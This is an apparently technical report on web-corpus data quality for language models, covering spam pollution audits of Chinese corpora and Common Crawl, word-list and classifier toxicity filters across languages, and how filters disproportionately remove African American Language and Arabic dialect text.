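|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 83.38 | 76.10 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 5.02 | 1.53 |
| mC4 | 25.41 | 0.31 | 23.17 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| HPLT | 4.95 | 1.95 | 1.61 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| CulturaX | 3.36 | 0.15 | 2.45 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| ChineseWebText | 2.35 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 1.73 |
| ROOTS | 2.02 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.79 |
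| WanJuan | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| MAP-CC | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| SkyPile | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| CCI3-HQ | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| WuDao | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

OSCAR comes first largely because its makers released it as nearly raw text. They use a blocklist to label adult sites but let users decide whether to remove them. *GlotCC* (2024) describes another web corpus whose developers adopted the same policy, mainly because the blocklist wrongly flags some sites. OSCAR's figure therefore reflects the text a developer starts with and is little evidence of how well filters work.

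CulturaX is better evidence about filtering because its developers built it from mC4 and OSCAR. Its figure of 3.36% is far below those for both sources, so its cleaning seems to have removed most of their spam. The remaining spam is mainly gambling, as in mC4, and 69% of the polluted tokens in CulturaX also occur in mC4.

The five corpora with less than 1% pollution are all specifically Chinese collections. Their developers filtered them, but some also started from better sources. WanJuan, for example, includes books, patents and textbooks, and CCI3-HQ draws on trusted Chinese websites. The audit cannot separate the effect of these sources from that of the filters.

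### False alarms in the cleanest corpora

The labelling model mislabelled about 2.7% of a test set. To measure the effect of such errors, the team randomly changed the same share of labels in each Common Crawl snapshot. The total never moved by more than 1.55 percentage points, which is small for figures between 35% and 80%.

The same errors would matter much more in a clean corpus. Almost all the long tokens in WuDao are normal, so mislabelling 2.7% of them would raise its figure from 0.50% to about 3.2%. The model flagged only 0.50% of WuDao's long tokens, so its false alarm rate there must be much lower than 2.7%, but a large part of that 0.50% could still be false alarms.

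Some of the examples that Zhang and colleagues publish look like mistakes. One of SkyPile's adult tokens is 性和准确性, which they translate as "sex and accuracy". The character 性 can mean "sex", but it is also a suffix like the English "-ity". The token is probably the end of a phrase such as 可靠性和准确性, "reliability and accuracy". CCI3-HQ has a similar token ending in "creativity", and ROOTS has one ending in "transparency". The video tokens in ROOTS include the Chinese name of UN Web TV.

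The small differences between the cleanest corpora are therefore poor evidence that one is cleaner than another, but the gap between these corpora and mC4 or OSCAR is too large for such mistakes to explain.

### Why the 2025 estimate for mC4 was lower

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that 2.14% of mC4's Chinese text was polluted, based on a direct count. They also estimated 3.13% indirectly from the order in which a tokenizer had added its tokens, since BPE tends to add common tokens first. The 2026 figure of 25.41% is about twelve times the direct count.

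Most of the gap between the 2025 and 2026 estimates probably comes from the denominator. In 2025 the team divided the polluted text by all Chinese text, including one- and two-character tokens. In 2026 it divided by only the text in long tokens. If a sample has 100,000 characters, with 8,000 in long tokens and 2,000 of those in polluted tokens, the pollution is 2% by the first measure and 25% by the second.

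The 2025 calculation also weighted each token by its size in bytes, so longer tokens counted for more. The two studies used different tokenizers and samples, and a tokenizer that learns fewer long phrases gives a lower pollution figure for the same text. Neither percentage is wrong, but the 2025 figure is closer to what most readers would expect "2% of the text" to mean.

### ChineseWebText before and after stricter filtering

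ChineseWebText is available as a full corpus and as a cleaner subset of documents with high quality scores. Polluted tokens made up 2.35% of the full corpus and 0.50% of the subset.

About three-quarters of this drop was in the anomalous category, which fell from 1.73% to 0.37%. Some of these tokens seem to come from formatting errors. Examples from the full corpus include "n previous post" and "n next item", where the stray *n* is probably left over from "\n", the code for a line break. The same error appears in other categories, and the model labelled "n in daily life" as adult content.

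To achieve this, the stricter filter cut the corpus from 1.42 terabytes to about 0.6. If long tokens are equally common in the kept and discarded text, about 3.7% of the long tokens it discarded were polluted and the rest were normal.

Much of the discarded text may have been poor in other ways, such as badly written or repetitive. The audit cannot be used to check this, because it measures only the spam that remains in a corpus, not the good text that the filters removed. A developer could therefore score close to zero by keeping only government websites.

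### Common Crawl from 2021 to 2026

Zhang and colleagues also audited Common Crawl itself, using 1% of the Chinese text in each February's snapshot. The table again gives percentages of long Chinese tokens.

| Year | All polluted | Adult | Gambling | Gaming | Video | Anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35.35 | 24.73 | 5.31 | 0.40 | 3.93 | 0.98 |
| 2022 | 61.87 | 54.53 | 1.05 | 0.16 | 4.75 | 1.38 |
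| 2023 | 62.90 | 55.86 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 4.89 | 1.37 |
| 2024 | 34.83 | 28.01 | 1.48 | 0.33 | 3.86 | 1.16 |
| 2025 | 38.01 | 30.53 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 5.05 | 1.47 |
| 2026 | 79.52 | 68.72 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 8.39 | 2.12 |

The total for 2026 is high even without phrases like "watch online". If the whole video category were excluded, polluted tokens would still be 71% of the total.

By a rough calculation, polluted tokens make up about a fifth of all Chinese text in the 2026 snapshot. The two mC4 studies together suggest that long normal tokens make up about 6% of ordinary Chinese text. The snapshot had almost four polluted tokens for every long normal one, which would mean about 24 characters of polluted tokens for every 100 characters of ordinary text. This estimate assumes that the tokenizers in the two studies behaved alike, and it leaves out the shorter words on spam pages.

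The falling share of gambling terms seems to reflect a real decline, not just an increase in adult terms, because gambling terms also became about eight times rarer relative to normal tokens. Zhang and colleagues note that the decline is consistent with stricter enforcement against cross-border gambling aimed at Chinese users.

The share of adult content halved between 2023 and 2024, then more than doubled between 2025 and 2026. These changes are harder to interpret because with only one snapshot a year, a large spam network that happened to be in one February's crawl could look like a trend. A crawler caught in a spider pool, for example, may collect huge numbers of similar pages. Auditing several months from the same year would show how much the figure normally varies.

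The amount of spam in a crawl can also depend on how the crawler chooses pages. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which describes HPLT's second version, reports on a manual check of pages from different crawls. Pages from the newer Common Crawl snapshots were about half as likely as the others to contain unnatural text. The developers think this is probably because Common Crawl introduced a new way of ranking sites in 2017 that is better at avoiding spam. The change predates the first snapshot in the Chinese audit, so it cannot explain the later swings.

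The audit used Common Crawl's ready-made plain text, which includes menus and has not been deduplicated or filtered for quality, so developers would not normally train a model on it without further processing. Still, the 2026 figure means that filters for Chinese have more spam to remove than they did a year earlier, at least in that snapshot.

### How quickly spam vocabulary changes

The team also compared the tokens in each category from one year to the next using Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens that appear in both years divided by the number that appear in either. If two lists of 100 tokens have 50 in common, the overlap is 50 / 150, or 0.33.

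| Category | Top 10 tokens | Top 100 tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Video | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Adult | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Anomalous | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Gambling | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Gambling vocabulary changes fastest at every level. An overlap of 0.15 means that two yearly lists of equal size would share only about a quarter of their tokens. Adult and video sites keep using the same popular phrases, but the rarer ones change quickly.

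Some of this turnover comes from sampling. Rare tokens can enter or leave the vocabulary by chance, so even two samples from the same snapshot would not match perfectly. But this also affects normal tokens, and their overlap across the full vocabulary is still more than three times that of gambling tokens.

Spam vocabulary also differs between corpora. Of the 106,671 polluted tokens in the eleven corpora, 96% occur in only one, and 252 occur in at least eight. A blocklist built from one corpus would therefore miss most of the spam phrases in another. It could still catch a lot of spam if it included the few phrases that account for many of the occurrences.

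### Spam measurements in other languages

No published audit applies the same method to another language, but several studies have counted spam or adult pages in other ways. The closest comparison is a manual check of HPLT 3.0, in which fluent speakers of 23 languages marked problems in random documents, on average about 350 per language. "Unnatural" text included keyword lists for search engines, pages that were mostly boilerplate, and obvious machine translation. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

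| Language | Pornographic documents | Unnatural documents |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0–3% | 2–8% |
| English | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Russian | 0–1% | 2–5% |
| French | 0–4% | 10–21% |
| Japanese | 0–2% | 13–23% |
| Norwegian Bokmål | 2–7% | 2–7% |
| Czech | 0–1% | 24–30% |

Chinese does not stand out here. The results also fit the audit's figures for HPLT reasonably well (1.95% adult and 4.95% in total), although one study counted documents and the other counted tokens. The column for unnatural text is less reliable, because one Czech reader marked 34% of documents as unnatural and another marked only 1%. Differences between languages may therefore be partly due to differences between readers.

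Luccioni and Viviano (*What's in the Box?*, 2021) searched 5.8 million unfiltered English pages from the Common Crawl snapshot of late 2020. They found at least one sexual term from their list on 2.36% of pages, and ten or more on 0.73%. These figures are much lower than the 24.73% for adult content in the Chinese snapshot of February 2021, but the units are too different to tell how much the languages differ. They also scored the pages with a perplexity filter. Ten or more sexual terms appeared on 0.08% of pages in the best-scoring third, compared with 1.98% in the worst-scoring third.

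Other counts vary widely by corpus. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), a paper on OSCAR, reports that a blocklist marked 32,870 of 52 million French documents as adult, or 0.06%. This count leaves out adult sites that are not on the list. *Quality at a Glance* reports that more than 10% of the sampled sentences were pornographic in 11 languages of CCAligned, an older collection of web text paired with translations.

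The Chinese audit did not include FineWeb2, so the spam in its Chinese part remains unmeasured. Studies of two other languages show that its filters let spam through. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) reports that AI agents searching the Slovak part for faults found two networks of pornographic doorway pages. One consisted of video tags machine-translated into Slovak and accounted for 52,354 documents (0.198%). The other mixed tags with scraps of Slovak sentences and accounted for 94,946 documents (0.359%). Penedo and colleagues had removed adult sites with a blocklist, but these pages were spread across many unrelated domains. The true amount of spam is probably higher, since these are only the networks the agents found.

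In Thai web text, the main concern was pages from gambling sites. Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (*Mangosteen*, 2025) found such pages in FineWeb2 and built a stricter pipeline to remove them and other poor text.

| Step | Thai FineWeb2 documents left |
|---|---|
| Start | 35.9 million |
| Language check | 35.9 million |
| Quality rules adapted to Thai | 19.1 million |
| Deduplication | 17.9 million |
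| Filters for adult content, gambling and personal data | 17.1 million |

The last step removed about 4.5% of the documents that reached it. This is not an estimate of spam in the corpus, because the step also covers personal data and earlier steps had already removed some spam. The team had raised the minimum length from 50 words to 200 after finding that most shorter Thai pages in a Common Crawl sample were low quality or came from pornography and gambling sites. The rule must also have removed good short pages, which the team did not count.

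### Why the method does not work directly in English

English tokenizers usually split text at spaces before BPE starts merging. BPE can then join letters into "casino", but it cannot join "best", "online" and "casino" into one token. Each of those words also appears on ordinary pages, so their individual counts are weak evidence of spam.

Zhang and colleagues trained tokenizers with 150,000-token vocabularies on Chinese and English text from Common Crawl. They found 76,404 polluted tokens in the Chinese vocabulary and 413 in the English one. They warn that the low English count does not mean English has less spam, and suggest looking for whole phrases or sentences instead.

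A simple way to look for spam is to count frequent word sequences. Oepen and colleagues did this for HPLT 3.0 by listing the five most common sequences of each length from one to five words, excluding those that began or ended with a stop word. In some languages, the lists contained adult or betting phrases, which were more prominent than in the previous version of the corpus. Five phrases per length can reveal a problem but are far too few to measure it. A longer list, labeled using search results as in the Chinese audit, could give comparable figures for English.

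The original method might work better in Japanese and Thai, which are also written without spaces between words, but an auditor would have to train a new tokenizer without the usual safeguards. *LLM-jp* (2024), a report on a project to build open Japanese models, explains that the developers split the text before training their tokenizer partly to keep out long, meaningless phrases from particular websites. This improves the vocabulary but would hide the phrases an audit needs to find.

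## Toxicity and sensitive-content filters across languages

Toxicity filters target hatred, violence and abuse as well as pornographic spam, and filters for Chinese text may also target politics. A method that works for one of these can fail on another. The table shows how two common methods, a word list and a classifier trained to recognise hateful text, would probably treat four invented sentences.

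| Kind of text | Example | Word list | Hate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | "People from that valley are thieves and should be driven out." | Keeps it, because every word is ordinary | Removes it |
| Sexual | "A condom prevents pregnancy during sex." | Removes it if "sex" is listed | Keeps it |
| Mentions a slur | "The dictionary marks [slur] as offensive." | Removes it | Should keep it, but may react to the word |
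| Sensitive to a government | "Wei Jingsheng was born in Beijing in 1950." | Removes it if the list includes dissidents | Keeps it |

A word that is usually an insult can be harmless in context. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that the many instances of "bitch" in a collection of historical newspapers all referred to dogs or other animals.

Developers also define toxicity differently. Arnett and colleagues score text for violence and for bias based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, but have no category for pornography. Boukhalfa and colleagues' Arabic pipeline scores toxicity, sexual content, violence, harm, hate and extremism separately. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's English test, the widely used toxicity classifier Perspective API removed only about 0.1% of mentions of people, far fewer than C4's word list did.

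### The C4 word list in other languages

C4's list came from the stock photo company Shutterstock, which used it to filter search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* describes the choice of words as subjective and based on the question "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" A photo site loses little by leaving a word out of its suggestions, but C4 discards every page that contains a listed word.

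The English part of C4 on Hugging Face takes up 305 gigabytes with this filter and 380 without it, so the list removed about a fifth of the text. The loss can be this large even if listed words are rare. If each sentence independently has a 1% chance of containing one, a page of 20 sentences has an 18% chance of removal (1 − 0.99²⁰), and a page of 100 sentences has a 63% chance.

*mT5* applied the same rule to mC4's 101 languages, using lists from the same project. Shutterstock had invited anyone to add words, particularly in languages other than English. Hugging Face's *LDNOOBW V2*, an expanded collection, has lists for 75 languages, and its maintainers still ask native speakers to review them. Many of mC4's languages therefore probably had no list, and every page in those languages would have passed this filter.

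Translating the English list would be a poor way to fill the gaps. A dictionary may translate "cock" as 公鸡, which means only the bird. The translated list would then remove Chinese pages about poultry and miss the vulgar word. Adding Latin-letter transcriptions, as *LDNOOBW V2* does for other scripts, would create further collisions. For example, the vulgar verb 操 and the surname 曹 both become "cao".

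### A network switch that matches a sexual term

Here is an invented sentence from a shop that sells computer equipment:

这款24口交换机适合小型办公室使用。

A Chinese product page might say, "This 24-port switch suits small offices." The Chinese for "24-port switch" is 24口交换机, which combines 24, 口 ("port") and 交换机 ("switch"). But 口 and the next character, 交, together form 口交 ("oral sex"). A program that searches for 口交 anywhere in the text finds a match, and under mC4's rule one match is enough to remove the page.

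Word-list filters can wrongly block a harmless word that contains a listed one, such as the town name Scunthorpe. English filters can avoid most of these errors by requiring a space or punctuation mark on each side of a listed word. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a filter must either accept a match anywhere or split the text into words first.

Correct splitting solves this case because none of the resulting words is 口交, but splitting can also go wrong. In a 2016 discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers track their work, participants noticed that their software seemed to cut Chinese words into single characters. A filter that checked those characters against a word list would never find a two-character insult. The draft list of bad words in the same discussion also included the name "benjamin".

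A developer could instead add an exception, so that 口交 does not count when 换 follows it. This works for network switches, but every other collision needs its own exception. Single characters are worse, because a list with 操 would match 体操 ("gymnastics") and the name of the warlord Cao Cao (曹操).

Longer entries carry more context. *Automatically Generating a Large, Culture-Specific Blocklist for China* (2018) used phrases of up to three words to search for censored websites, because a word such as "destroy" or "Party" is weak evidence of a page's politics by itself. Longer entries miss more variants, as with gambling terms.

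Some filters exclude whole sites. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a blocklist of sites where the share of pages with banned expressions exceeded 0.005, presumably meaning one page in 200. The developers chose to catch more harmful sites at the risk of blocking harmless ones, and they acknowledge that the list includes many harmless sites. A similar rule for Chinese could exclude a retailer's entire site if 1% of its pages sold 24-port switches.

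### How developers train toxicity classifiers

A classifier can use context that a word list ignores, but it needs labelled examples. For English, developers often start with online comments. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a classifier trained on 320,000 examples from Jigsaw, a collection of labelled comments. On 50,000 Common Crawl documents, its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with Perspective API's, but the two classifiers could be making the same mistakes.

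Few other languages have as many labelled comments, so Arnett and colleagues used a language model to label text. They were preparing a collection of public-domain books and newspapers, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. An existing classifier for web text performed poorly on this collection. It gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and seemed too sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army".

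The team first scored a small set of passages by hand, from 0 to 3 on each of the five dimensions. A passage that objectively mentions a stereotype or an act of violence gets 0, and one that openly promotes hatred gets 3. The annotators ignored slurs when scoring so that the classifier would not simply react to certain words. The team used these scores to choose a model and refine its instructions. Claude 3 Haiku often refused or scored too high, and GPT-3.5 tended to score too low, so the team chose Llama 3.1, which labelled two million passages in Latin and eight modern European languages.

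About 640,000 of these passages became training data for a smaller classifier, Celadon. Celadon processes 100,000 passages in five minutes, compared with 3.4 hours for Llama, according to *Common Corpus* (2025), a report on the collection that Celadon was built to filter.

Celadon's unweighted accuracy is misleading. It gave the right score for disability bias 98.5% of the time, but nearly 98% of the training passages scored 0 for disability bias, so a classifier that always answered 0 would do almost as well. Celadon scored between 70% and 75% on the five dimensions under a weighted measure that accounts for the rarity of higher scores. The reference labels came from Llama, so both measures reflect agreement with Llama rather than with human readers.

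### A fixed 5% in nine languages

*Apertus* (2025), the report on two open Swiss language models, describes a multilingual filter trained partly on the same labels. It covers English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. As in FineWeb2-HQ, the team trained a small neural network for each language on XLM-RoBERTa embeddings. These networks learned to separate toxic from non-toxic examples, and the team removed the 5% of documents scored as most toxic in each language.

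The team counted an example in Arnett and colleagues' data as toxic if its total score was above zero. Llama was very sensitive to any description of violence, and about seven in ten passages with a nonzero total in Celadon's training set have a nonzero violence score. A classifier trained on such examples may therefore rate an account of a battle as more toxic than calmly worded prejudice.

The Chinese classifier has a different weakness. The published source list for Arnett and colleagues' data includes no Chinese collection, and the Apertus team added a set of Chinese comments labelled for sexism. If those comments supplied most of its toxic examples, the classifier had little chance to learn to recognise racial or religious hatred in Chinese.

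Removing a fixed share also causes errors that no classifier can avoid. Suppose two languages have 1,000 pages each, and the classifier ranks every toxic page above every harmless one:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic pages | 10 | 80 |
| Pages removed | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless pages removed | 40 | 0 |
| Toxic pages left | 0 | 30 |

A single score threshold would remove more text from languages with more toxic text, but only if a score of 0.9 meant the same thing in every language. It probably does not, because the nine classifiers were trained on different examples.

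### Error rates in Arabic and Chinese

Published error rates for single languages are hard to compare because each team uses its own labels and test texts. Boukhalfa and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for six types of risk in Arabic. The scores range from 0.857 for harm, which the team calls the most ambiguous category, to 0.975 for sexual content. The team tested the classifier on held-out samples of the data they had labelled for training, so the scores may overstate how well it works on other pages.

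A Chinese test used texts from the corpus that the classifier was meant to screen. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ChineseWebText 2.0*, combined public Chinese corpora into a collection of 3.8 terabytes and gave every text a toxicity score. They built their fastText classifier in three steps:

1. They trained a first version on four Chinese datasets of toxic and harmless text, plus 80,000 texts from their own corpus that they assumed to be harmless.
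2. This version scored a further sample from the corpus. The language model Qwen2.5-32B then judged every text that scored above 0.5.
3. They added these judgements to the training data and retrained the classifier, going through the process twice.

The second step is useful because it supplies harmless texts that the classifier had misclassified as toxic. It does little to help the classifier catch toxic texts that the first version scored below 0.5, because Qwen never received them.

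The team then checked 300 texts that the classifier had marked as toxic and 300 it had marked as harmless. They found that 251 of the first group were toxic, a precision of 84%, and 293 of the second group were harmless. The team calls this second rate, 97.67%, "specificity", but that term normally means the share of all harmless texts that a classifier marks correctly.

The seven missed texts suggest that the classifier found only a small share of the corpus's toxic text. Of about 1.5 billion texts, only 1.63 million scored above the final cut-off of 0.99, and at 84% precision, about 1.4 million of those are toxic. If seven in every 300 of the remaining texts are also toxic, the classifier missed about 35 million and found only 4% of the total. Seven is a small number to extrapolate from, but even if only 1% of the remaining texts were toxic, the classifier would have found less than a tenth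 of the toxic text. This calculation assumes that the test used the same cut-off and that the 300 texts were a random sample of those below it.

### Sensitive words in Chinese corpora

Chinese developers often speak of "sensitive" words, a broader category than toxic ones. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, collected 13 lists of such words dating from 2004 to 2014, with 9,054 different entries. All 13 lists included the name of the human rights activist Wei Jingsheng (魏京生). The government also objects to coarse language. Quartz's *China wants vulgarities like “your mom” erased from the internet* reports that the head of China's internet regulator gave companies 25 examples of expressions the government wanted removed.

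The lists used for training data are less well documented. Zeng and colleagues say they collected PanGu-α's 724 sensitive words by hand, because harmful or sensitive pages "would mislead our generative model". Their description of the filter does not give the words or topics. The *ChineseWebText 2.0* team names drugs, violence and racial discrimination as examples of what its list targets, and cites risks to "national security and social ethics". Neither description makes clear whether a page about Wei Jingsheng would count as sensitive.

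The rules for using a word list can matter as much as its entries. mC4 allows no listed words, PanGu-α allows up to three, and *ChineseWebText 2.0* removes a text if listed words make up more than half the characters in any line. The table applies these rules to three invented pages, assuming all three filters use the same list.

| Page | mC4 | PanGu-α | *ChineseWebText 2.0* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop page with the sentence about a 24-port switch | Removes | Keeps | Keeps: 2 of 18 characters match |
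| Encyclopedia article with 魏京生 as its heading and in 20 sentences | Removes | Depends on whether repeats count | Removes: the heading is 100% listed |
| Sex advertisement with ten different listed words in long sentences | Removes | Removes | Keeps |

The line rule keeps the shop page and the advertisement but removes an entire biography because of its heading. A later classifier may still remove the advertisement.

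PanGu-α dates from 2021, before China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect in August 2023. The measures require providers to use training data from lawful sources and prohibit services from generating certain content, including pornography and incitement to subvert state power. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they affect an open corpus mainly through the companies that might train on it.

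Under TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, developers were not to use a source if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful. They were also to maintain a list of at least 10,000 keywords, nearly 14 times as many as in PanGu-α's list. Measuring the 5% requires an accurate filter, because a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of harmless pages would make a completely clean source appear to be at the limit.

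### Removing, labelling or rewriting

The main argument for removing toxic text from pretraining data is that a model may reproduce it. Developers can also train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, or check its answers before users see them. But Arnett and colleagues note that these safeguards are weaker for models with downloadable weights, because users can run them without the checks and cheaply undo the safety training. Removing the text before training does not depend on users leaving a safeguard in place. It is also the most direct way to comply with a law that restricts training data.

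One reason to keep flagged text is that the errors described above would permanently remove harmless text, a loss that matters more for languages with little text. A model may also need examples of hatred to recognise it, and a later section covers the evidence on this.

Alternatively, a dataset can include a score for each text and let developers decide what to exclude, as *ChineseWebText 2.0* does after its initial word filter. A developer can then choose a strict threshold for a children's chatbot and a loose one for a model that moderates comments. Developers can also down-weight doubtful text by including it less often. For example, a page with a toxicity score of 0.8 could have a one-in-five chance of entering the training mix. *LDNOOBW V2* similarly recommends using its word lists as one quality signal among several.

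Toxicity labels can also be included in the training text. Arnett and colleagues note that Google trained PaLM 2 with special tokens marking the toxicity of some of its text. They propose adding written warnings to mildly toxic passages and having Llama 3.1 rewrite the most toxic ones. Llama writes each warning in the language of the passage and explains why the content may be harmful. If it finds nothing toxic, it can write that instead, which provides a second check on passages Celadon wrongly flagged.

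Their thresholds are lenient. A passage needs a total score of at least 7 to qualify for rewriting, and each of the five dimensions contributes at most 3. Open racial hatred with no other form of toxicity therefore gets only a warning. A passage that scores 2 for racial bias, which means it clearly expresses prejudice, gets no treatment if its other scores are 0. The team chose these thresholds to preserve historical material and to allow for oversensitive labels.

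Rewriting can misrepresent historical text. When a passage contained only toxic beliefs, Llama rewrote all of it to argue against them. A model trained on the result would learn from Llama's text as if it were a nineteenth-century newspaper article. Adding a warning keeps the original wording, but a company legally required to exclude such text would still have to remove it.

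## Removal of dialects and of text by or about minorities

Language, quality and toxicity filters make more errors on some people's text than on others'. Researchers have measured this inequality by the dialect of a text, by who wrote it and by whom it mentions. These invented sentences show how the three can vary independently.

| Sentence and writer | In a minority dialect | By a member of a minority | Mentions a minority |
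|---|---|---|---|
| "He be fixing bikes on Saturdays," by a Black teenager | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Oil the chain once a month," by a Black engineer | No | Yes | No |
| "The club's first Black president retired in 1998," by a white reporter | No | No | Yes |

A filter that penalises unusual grammar would affect only the first sentence, while a word list that included "Black" would affect only the third. An audit of one kind of removal therefore provides little evidence about the other two.

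Most published audits cover English, and many concern groups in the United States. There is little evidence on Arabic and even less on Chinese.

### African American Language in web corpora

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own regular grammar, used by many African Americans and some other people. For example, "he be fixing bikes" means that he fixes bikes regularly, and "he at home" leaves out the "is" of mainstream English.

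In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 mostly English corpora for African American Language (AAL). They used an existing detector trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census data about race and ethnicity. The detector splits a score of one among four categories: African American, Hispanic, White and other. The team counted a document as AAL if the African American category scored highest.

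| Corpus | Documents counted as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered pool of web text | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 before its word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The figure for RedPajama-v2 is doubtful, because the document counts printed beside it work out to 0.39%. By either figure, AAL is rare even in lightly filtered text. Much of the shortage therefore arises before quality filtering, because few people write whole web pages in AAL.

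Two comparisons in the table are more informative about filters because in each, one corpus is a selection from the other. The share of pages picked out by the detector is about thirty times lower in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb, so selecting for educational value removed nearly all of them. C4's word list removed 37% of such pages (reducing them from 447,032 to 280,604), compared with about 8% of the corpus as a whole.

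Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, had already tested C4's word list with the same detector. They assigned each document to its highest-scoring category and found that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. One reason is that the list includes a form of a racial slur that some Black speakers use among themselves without hostility.

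### Errors in the dialect detector

All these figures depend on a detector designed for tweets, so Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics or language technology to check its results. The speakers read 1,054 texts from C4, including some that the word list had removed.

| Detector's score for AAL | Documents in C4 | Share in which readers found AAL features |
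|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% |

The detector was wrong more often than right in every band, and its most confident answers were the least accurate. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Others were in different varieties of English, including a passage in Hawaiian Creole. The detector has to divide its score among four categories, so it labels even a page of keywords that resembles none of them.

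The five bands contain about 60,000 documents, roughly a fifth of the documents the detector flagged in C4. Nobody checked the rest, which scored below 0.5. The true share of AAL in these corpora is probably even lower than the figure in the first table, unless the detector also missed a lot of it.

These errors do not undermine the finding about C4's word list. Readers found AAL more often in pages the list had removed than in pages it had kept, so the list probably removed real AAL at a higher rate than it removed the detector's false matches.

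However, the type of text may explain part of the gap between dialects. Before the word list was applied, about 15% of the pages that the detector picked out shared a sequence of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. In any dialect, song lyrics contain more swear words than shop pages. A fairer test would compare songs in AAL with songs in mainstream English, and likewise for posts, but neither study did this.

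Keeping more of the detected pages would not necessarily give a model good examples of AAL. Readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and some came from companies imitating AAL on social media. Readers also judged that about a quarter of the AAL texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed with one another on this no more often than chance would predict.

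### Sixteen filters tested on African American Language

Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters, including language identifiers, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers such as those of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. They used pages from RedPajama-v2 that a dialect detector had scored at 0.8 or higher, 235,490 of them for African American Language (AAL) and the same number for White-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL pages lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia articles as their examples of good text.

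The result is weakened because the test used the score range in which the detector performed worst. In C4, readers had confirmed AAL in only 23% to 31% of pages with scores that high. If the same holds in RedPajama-v2, about 70% of the "AAL" pages contained no AAL, and many may have been keyword lists that a quality filter should reject.

Suppose a filter gives real African American Language (AAL) pages and mainstream English pages the same average score, 0, and gives keyword lists −1. If 70% of the pages labelled AAL are actually keyword lists, the average for all pages with that label is −0.7. The filter would appear to penalise AAL even though it scores real AAL and mainstream English the same on average.

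The two sets also differed in average length (510 and 785 words), and some quality classifiers score longer pages higher. The team compared average scores, not removal rates at the thresholds developers use, so the "13 of 16" result does not show how much AAL any filter removes.

A second experiment used interview transcripts, hip-hop lyrics and tweets to avoid the detector's errors on web pages. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The experiment had no mainstream English from the same sources for comparison, so it shows that filters react to the type of text but not whether they also react to dialect.

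The evidence of unequal removal is therefore strong for C4's word list and weaker for the newer classifiers. Rerunning the 16 filters on pages that native speakers had confirmed as AAL, and on mainstream pages of similar length and type, would largely settle whether the filters remove AAL more often.

### Standard Arabic and its dialects

People across the Arab world learn Modern Standard Arabic at school and use it in news, books and official documents. In conversation they use regional dialects, which also appear in forums, comments and messages. Here is "I want to fix my bicycle now" in both:

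| Variety | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | أريد أن أصلح دراجتي الآن |
| Egyptian Arabic | عايز أصلح عجلتي دلوقتي |

Only the verb "fix" is the same. A filter trained on formal Arabic could easily treat the second sentence as poor writing.

In the AQL-Lite pipeline, Boukhalfa and colleagues deliberately remove dialectal Arabic. After rule-based filtering for form and repetition, a classifier trained on 70,000 hand-labelled samples identifies the documents in Modern Standard Arabic, and the pipeline drops the rest. This step cut the corpus from 325 billion tokens to 275 billion, a loss of 15%.

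The 50 billion tokens do not measure how much dialect the corpus contained, since some of the discarded text could be informal standard Arabic or pages that mix standard Arabic and dialect. The classifier was 99.96% accurate on held-out samples, but the team warns that near-duplicates in the training and test sets may have inflated this figure, and it has not tested the classifier on dialect text from other sources.

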